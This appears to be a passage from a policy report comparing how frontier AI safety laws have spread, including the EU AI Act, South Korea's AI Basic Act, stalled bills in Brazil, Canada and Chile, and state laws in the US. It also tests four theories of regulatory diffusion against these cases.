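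Nagrath argues that the Act could discourage American investment and help China, but she doesn't document any developer or training run that has moved because of it. Her evidence is that Chinese developers spend less on complying with European law because their chatbots receive only 0.03 per cent of European traffic. American developers could also spend less by giving up their European customers, but they have chosen to keep them.

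Developers do put data centres in new places, but usually for reasons other than safety regulation. Training a frontier model takes huge numbers of chips and as much electricity as a city. Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness found that companies in the EU paid two to three times as much for electricity as American ones. That difference would be a good reason to train in Texas even if the EU repealed the AI Act. The large data centre that OpenAI and its partners announced in the United Arab Emirates in May 2025 depended on American permission to export the chips. That project had more to do with energy, capital and export controls than with safety law.

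To attribute relocations to a safety rule, researchers would want to see developers leave soon after the rule took effect, while developers with similar energy costs and chip supplies but no such rule stayed. They would also need to rule out taxes and local planning disputes as causes. So far, claims about relocation rest mainly on predictions, as they did for most of the polluting industries discussed earlier.

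A race to the bottom could begin even if no developer relocates. A developer only has to persuade a government that it might leave, and officials can't easily tell a serious threat from a bluff. The threat would be most believable for research and internal use of AI, which don't have to happen where the developer sells its products.

Some developers may not need any of the four options, because they can ignore the rules. *Free, Open, and Untouchable* (Cerqueira Da Costa, 2026) argues that developers who publish open models from outside the EU face no meaningful consequences for breaking the Act. The Commission could order such a developer to stop offering its model, but Europeans who had already downloaded the weights could keep using them. If the company has no European office, staff or revenue, the Commission would also struggle to collect a fine.

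## Which countries have adopted frontier AI safety rules, and whether the rules bind

If a developer follows the EU's safety rules only in Europe, people elsewhere get the same protection only if their own governments require it. By December 2026, few governments had. Outside the EU, South Korea and three American states (California, New York and Illinois) had passed laws that make developers manage severe risks from frontier models, though New York's had not yet taken effect. Australia had announced a plan but had no bill. Many other governments had published strategies, guidelines and draft laws, which can make binding rules seem more widespread than they are.

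### Twenty jurisdictions, one provision at a time

Schwab and colleagues avoided this mistake by counting individual provisions rather than laws. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, they searched the official texts of twenty jurisdictions that have no frontier developer: the EU, France, Germany and seventeen others, from Australia to the United Arab Emirates. They found 101 relevant documents, including statutes, guidelines, strategies and bills, and looked in each for provisions on four subjects:

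- assessing risks that could cause grave harm or disrupt a whole sector;
- evaluating AI models and systems, or verifying claims about them;
- banning particular uses or abilities, and watching for breaches;
- reporting serious incidents.

For each provision, the survey records who has to act and whether the text is binding. It also records 205 absences, where a completed search of one jurisdiction on one subject found nothing. In an ordinary survey, a blank could mean either that a country has no rule or that nobody looked. Outside experts checked the results for every jurisdiction.

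Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions (fifteen in the paper's conclusion) had provisions on at least three of the subjects. But only 85 of the 382 provisions, or 22 per cent, were in binding law, and 44 of those were from the EU and Brazil. Many provisions also lacked something they would need to work.

| Subject | What was often missing |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Fewer than a quarter of provisions required anyone to send the assessment to a named authority |
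| Evaluation | Only 6 of 136 provisions were in binding law, and 90 relied at least partly on self-assessment |
| Bans | 56 per cent of the 127 bans did not say how anyone would detect a breach |
| Incident reports | Only 3 of 27 provisions set both a deadline and a penalty or other consequence |

The duties that matter most for frontier safety were the least common. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction in the sample legally required model developers to evaluate their models or report serious incidents, and only South Korea had a binding, economy-wide requirement that they assess risks.

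The paper is inconsistent about whether developers have a binding evaluation duty anywhere outside the EU. According to its abstract, they do not, but a later passage describes Article 30 of South Korea's AI law as imposing one. The abstract is probably right, because the Korean heading of Article 30, in the text published by the Korea Legislation Research Institute, refers to "support" for safety checks and certification.

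The study has other limits. Schwab and colleagues chose the jurisdictions for their regional spread and importance, so the 22 per cent figure is not an estimate for the world. They counted France and Germany separately from the EU, although both get their binding rules from it. They also based their four subjects partly on the EU AI Act, which made the EU likely to score well. They recorded each section of a document separately, so a long statute can count as more provisions than an equally strict short one.

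The text of an AI rule doesn't fully show its effect on companies, because even a text without legal force can still change what they do. In the United Arab Emirates, a bank that ignores the central bank's AI guidance risks losing its licence. In Chile, the consumer agency recommended that companies be open about their use of AI, and chatbots on commercial websites now identify themselves as AI.

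### South Korea wrote a European kind of law with an American number

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. Shin & Kim's *National Assembly passes the AI Basic Act* (2024) describes the country as the second jurisdiction, after the EU, to create a comprehensive legal framework for AI. Much of the Act concerns generative AI and "high-impact" uses such as medical care, hiring and loans, but Article 32 sets safety duties for the most capable systems.

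Under Article 32, a company must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, and set up a way to monitor and respond to incidents. It must send the results to the Minister of Science and ICT. In ZDNet Korea, 김 (2026), in *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로…안전관리 의무화 확산*, lists three conditions that a system must meet before these duties apply:

- its training took at least 10^26 operations;
- it uses the most advanced AI technology;
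- it could have a broad and serious effect on life, physical safety or basic rights.

The EU would presume that a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, but Korea's Article 32 would not cover it. A model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations would meet the first of Korea's three conditions, but its developer could still dispute the other two. Older models may also stop meeting the second condition as technology advances, which would end their duties under the article.

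| | EU AI Act | South Korea's AI Basic Act |
|---|---|---|
| Training threshold | 10^25 operations, which creates a presumption | 10^26 operations, as one of three conditions |
| Duty to report serious incidents | Yes | Not in the Act or its enforcement decree |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 30 million won, about €21,000 |
| Start of fines for frontier developers | 2 August 2026 | Deferred for at least a year from January 2026 |

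The Act also covers foreign developers. Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives* reports on a ministry briefing of 17 September 2025 about the draft decree. The draft required a foreign company to appoint a representative in South Korea if it had worldwide sales above 1 trillion won or AI service sales above 10 billion won. The ministry said no model in the world had yet reached the computing threshold, though it expected some to do so soon.

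The ministry also said that the threshold reflected an American national security memorandum and was less strict than the EU's. President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had used the same figure. California's SB 53 uses it too, but South Korea can't have copied it from that statute, because the ministry gave its briefing twelve days before Governor Newsom signed it. Both governments probably took the figure from American federal policy, which is another instance of Galton's problem. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but South Korea and California still use the figure in their laws.

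Other parts of the Act look more European. CEPA notes that it borrows the EU's language of risk and transparency but leaves out its outright bans and heavy pre-launch inspections. ECIPE, a think tank, argues that the law is not a copy of the EU's, partly because it both promotes and regulates the AI industry. *한국 인공지능기본법의 내용과 사회보장제도 내 한계* (양, 2025) calls it a mixture of the European and American models that leans towards promoting industry.

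South Korea's interest in AI legislation predates the EU's finished law. Its first comprehensive AI bill dates from 2021, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act*. The European Commission proposed the AI Act that same year. The final Korean law combined 19 bills, according to the OECD's *Basic Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

South Korea's legislators can't have learned from the results of the EU's frontier AI duties, which began to apply more than seven months after they voted. Emulation better explains the borrowed concepts, but a government that wanted only the prestige of a European-style law had no need to set a looser threshold than the EU's. Regulatory competition may explain that choice. The Act's first article lists "strengthening national competitiveness" among its aims, according to CSET's translation, *Framework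 Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*.

There is less evidence of coercion. The CCIA, an American technology lobby group, complained that South Korea's draft decree did not clearly separate developers' duties from those of companies that build on their models (CCIA, 2025). The ministry kept the decree largely as drafted and rejected calls to suspend the duties, according to *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* (Yoo, 2025). It did suspend fines, but that helped Korean companies as well as American ones.

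### A duty without a fine

The suspension makes South Korea a possible case of hollow adoption. At the September 2025 briefing, the ministry said it planned to keep its power to investigate companies and order corrections during the grace period. But the International Trade Administration, a US government agency, says investigations are also generally on hold in 2026, except in cases of serious harm such as deaths. In documents quoted by IAPP, the ministry describes the intended result as an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium".

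Even without fines, companies have some reason to prepare for the end of Korea's grace period. But a fine of €21,000 would matter little to a frontier developer, so compliance will depend more on the developer's concern for its reputation and its relations with the Korean government.

South Korea's incident reporting rules are also unfinished. According to Baker Botts, a draft safety notice from September 2025 covered incident management and set deadlines. Schwab and colleagues found that a draft notice for developers above the threshold was still out for consultation in the summer of 2026. Until South Korea adopts such a rule, its clearest reporting provision is in voluntary guidelines that ask financial companies to tell their supervisor about serious AI incidents. Those guidelines don't address developers such as OpenAI.

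Korean legislators are already trying to amend the Act, and introduced nine bills to do so between 22 June and 3 August 2026, according to 안 (2026), *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*. One would let the state designate and manage models that threaten national security or public safety, regardless of how much computing power their developers used.

The government's own plans are more cautious. On 6 November, its national AI strategy committee decided to clarify companies' existing duties rather than add new ones (김, 2026, *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*). The committee made an exception for cases where AI misuse becomes a real danger to people and existing law can't deal with it, which leaves room for a response to an incident like Australia's Medicare breach.

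### Bills that copied Europe and then stalled

Brazil's main AI bill, introduced in 2023, sorts AI systems by risk, as the EU's AI Act does. The Senate approved it in late 2024, after companies had persuaded legislators to weaken some of the high-risk provisions. It would require AI providers to report serious incidents but would let a sectoral authority set the deadline. At the end of July 2026, the bill was still in committee.

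Brazil has 18 binding provisions on general-purpose AI, more than any other jurisdiction in the sample except the EU, spread across criminal, electoral and judicial rules. For example, the council that governs Brazil's courts requires courts to report incidents involving generative AI within 72 hours. None of the provisions requires frontier developers to assess or evaluate their models, or to report incidents, so the number of binding provisions is a poor guide to frontier safety regulation.

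Canada's government proposed the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in 2022, a bill that CEPA describes as mirroring Europe's efforts. It lapsed when Parliament's session ended in January 2025, and Canada's 2026 strategy instead promises to expand the country's AI safety institute. Canada also has a voluntary code for developers, but a Canadian expert told Schwab and colleagues that the code carries little weight because the major frontier developers have not signed it.

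The same expert did not expect Canada to return to a general AI law, and said this was because the government was prioritising the commercialisation of AI. That supports the view that competition weakens rules, though it is only one person's account. The government could also have made the same decision because it was concerned about how Washington would react.

Chile's drafters followed the EU more closely, and an expert there described the government's revised bill as closely modelled on the AI Act. Universities, companies and campaigners all opposed the bill at public hearings, and the government that took office in March 2026 has not supported it. Kenya and Nigeria also have ambitious bills. If all four countries passed their bills, they would have binding duties on developers that Japan, Canada and Britain lack.

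Schwab and colleagues note that countries with smaller AI industries have drafted some of the strictest rules, while several with larger industries prefer voluntary ones. Regulatory competition could produce this pattern, since a country with more AI companies has more to lose. But introducing a bill is easy, and the countries with smaller industries may also hesitate once they have to pay for a regulator or risk losing access to a product. None of them has had to make that choice yet.

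Vietnam's National Assembly adopted an AI law in December 2025, and it took effect in March 2026. The law sorts AI systems by risk, much as the EU's does, but South Korea's Act was a model closer to home. In October 2025 the Vietnamese website Pháp luật and Phát triển published a chapter-by-chapter summary of the Korean Act. The summary shows that Vietnamese lawyers were interested in the Act, but it doesn't show that the drafters copied it. South Korea could itself have taken a risk category from the EU, so if Vietnam's law shares a category with both, it could have come from either.

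A law that classifies AI systems by risk can regulate a hospital's chatbot without placing a duty on the company that trained the underlying model. Vietnam therefore counts as an adopter of frontier safety rules only if it also places a duty on such companies and has a regulator able to enforce it.

### Japan and Britain rely on cooperation

Japan's parliament passed an AI law in May 2025, but the law mainly promotes research and use and contains no penalties. Schwab and colleagues found 25 Japanese provisions on general-purpose AI, none of them in binding law. Japan has focused on guidance and the voluntary Hiroshima process, which it launched while chairing the G7 in 2023, and has not copied the EU's system of fines.

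Japanese guidance can be more demanding than it looks. An expert told Schwab and colleagues that companies take a ministry's guidance to mean "obey". The government's 2026 guidelines for buying generative AI require tests before release and again after a major update. They apply only to government suppliers, but a developer may find it easiest to run the same tests for its other customers. This would be a small version of the Brussels effect, driven by a government's purchasing rather than by a whole market.

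Britain has 44 provisions on general-purpose AI, nearly as many as Australia, which has the most outside the EU. Twelve are binding, all in two statutes, one on online safety and one on crime and policing. None places a duty on the developer of a general-purpose model. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models for dangerous abilities, but only models that companies choose to submit, and it can't order a developer to fix what it finds.

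Of the eleven jurisdictions with an AI evaluation body, only the EU has given that body power to act on its findings. Britain's institute lacks this power, and the governments that copied it reproduced the weakness.

It is hard to say why Britain and Japan have not gone further. Both may want to attract AI companies, avoid a dispute with the United States, or wait for better evidence, and each motive would lead to the same lack of a statute. Drafting records rarely show why a government has not written a rule.

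### Copying between American states

American states can copy one another more easily than countries can. New York's rewritten law follows California's closely, and in November 2026 the state was registering the companies the law covers. California, New York and Illinois passed frontier laws within about ten months. South Korea was the only country to pass one among the seventeen jurisdictions outside the EU that Schwab and colleagues studied.

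New York's borrowing from California is unusual, however. *Patterns of Textual Similarity in U.S. State AI Legislation*, a conference paper presented in April 2026, analysed more than 600 state AI bills from 2017 to 2025. It found that states rarely copied text from one another, and mostly copied definitions when they did. Bills within the same state often repeated one another. The paper attributes similar wording to copying, but also to similar meaning, legislative habits and the wish to send a signal.

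A definition is easy to borrow because legislators can agree on what a frontier model is even if they disagree about what its developer must do. A shared definition also helps companies, because they don't have to work out separately in each state whether the law covers them.

Some US bills also copy language from model bills, which are templates that advocacy groups or companies write for legislators. Researchers at Brown University and the American Civil Liberties Union compared 1,804 state and federal bills introduced between 2023 and April 2025 with model bills (Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, 2026, *Making Sense of AI Policy Using Computational Tools*). A civil rights group's template was the basis for one bill in Congress and shared substantial language with 11 others, in Congress and in states such as Illinois and Washington. Another template, reportedly promoted by the software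 company Workday, matched bills in seven states.

The two studies are compatible, because two states that use the same template will have similar bills even if neither legislature has looked at the other's. This is how Galton's problem arises. The two templates account for about 19 bills, or roughly 1 per cent of a sample that size, although Pham and colleagues present them as examples rather than a full count.

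Neither study offers much direct evidence about frontier safety rules. About 30 per cent of the bills that Pham and colleagues examined would set up task forces, and many others cover single uses such as health care. Their sample also ends before California passed SB 53. But the studies suggest what to look for in other countries. If American states mostly borrow definitions, foreign governments, which also have to translate, are even less likely to copy whole passages. A shared computing threshold, such as 10^26 operations, may be the clearest evidence of borrowing.

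### How many imitators does the EU have?

In an assessment for CEPA, Anda Bologa concludes that the EU AI Act has inspired few other countries. Bologa found that only Canada and Brazil were drafting similar frameworks, though two laws in Peru echo the EU's. Britain, Japan, Singapore, Australia and others had chosen lighter approaches. Bologa suggests several reasons, including the Act's complexity, the cost of compliance before a product earns any money, and a widespread belief that AI offers more benefits than risks.

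Some of this count is now out of date. Canada's bill has lapsed, Vietnam has a law, and Australia has moved towards binding duties. Chile's bill counts as an imitation of the EU's AI Act, but it is not law. Norway is adopting the Act itself, which is closer to harmonisation than imitation because Norway, as a member of the European Economic Area, has agreed to take on the EU's single-market rules.

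Calling a law "similar to the EU AI Act" can mean that it sorts AI systems by the risk of their use, or that it treats general-purpose models as a separate category. Governments have borrowed the first feature much more than the second. Schwab and colleagues found no other jurisdiction in their sample that had adopted the general-purpose category by name, and only South Korea had joined the EU in using a computing threshold to decide which models a law covers.

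Peru may have imitated the EU's AI rules, but it did not adopt the parts that would make a frontier developer safer. CEPA says Peru's laws echo the EU's, but Schwab and colleagues found only bans there, with no definition of general-purpose AI and no provisions on risk assessment, evaluation or incident reporting.

On frontier safety, CEPA's conclusion if anything gives the EU too much credit. South Korea's Article 32 has the same basic design as the EU's Article 55, with a computing threshold followed by duties to assess and reduce risk. Future of Privacy Forum's *SK AI Framework Act Comparison Table* (2025) covers both Acts and notes the Korean duty to submit results to the minister. But South Korea took its threshold figure from the United States, and its penalty is tiny by European standards.

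The EU can influence countries that do not copy its AI Act. Switzerland has no general AI law, and experts told Schwab and colleagues that it relies on the Act's reach beyond the EU's borders. If developers sell the same model in Zurich as in Paris, the Swiss government can get some of the benefit of European testing without paying for a regulator, though it would have little recourse if a developer treated Swiss customers differently. A strong de facto Brussels effect, in which companies follow EU rules abroad, could therefore weaken the de jure effect, in which other governments adopt similar rules. Vogel and Bradford expected the opposite, because companies that already follow strict rules would lobby other governments to adopt them.

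### The cases against the four views

The table compares each case with the four views of how rules spread. "Unclear" means the available evidence neither supports nor contradicts a view.

| Case | Large markets carry strict rules | Competition weakens rules | Governments learn or imitate | Powerful governments decide | What the evidence cannot separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea: binding duty, fines deferred | Unclear | Supported by the looser threshold and the stated aim of competitiveness | Supported for imitation, but not for learning from results | Weak, since the ministry kept its decree despite American objections | Whether competition or caution about a new law led to the deferral of fines |
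| Japan: guidance and purchasing rules | Unclear | Plausible | Plausible, through the G7 | Unclear | Competition, legal culture and concern about Washington |
| Brazil: bill not passed | Unclear | Supported by the changes companies won | Supported by the risk categories | Unclear | Whether drafters admired the EU's law or judged that it suited Brazil |
| Canada: bill lapsed | Unclear | Supported by one expert's account | Supported for the original bill | Plausible | Competition and concern about Washington |
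| Vietnam: law in force, reach over frontier developers unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Plausible | Unclear | European and Korean influence, and almost everything else |
| Britain: voluntary testing | Unclear | Plausible | Supported in reverse, since others copied its institute | Plausible | Competition, American pressure and waiting for evidence |
| Switzerland: no general AI law | Supported by its reliance on the EU | Plausible | Unclear | Unclear | Reliance on EU rules and a general preference for light regulation |
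| New York: close copy of California's law | Plausible, since one set of rules is cheaper for companies | Mixed, since the rewrite narrowed the original bill but kept binding duties | Supported for imitation, but not for learning from results | Contradicted by the federal government's opposition | Imitation and the wish to spare companies a second set of rules |
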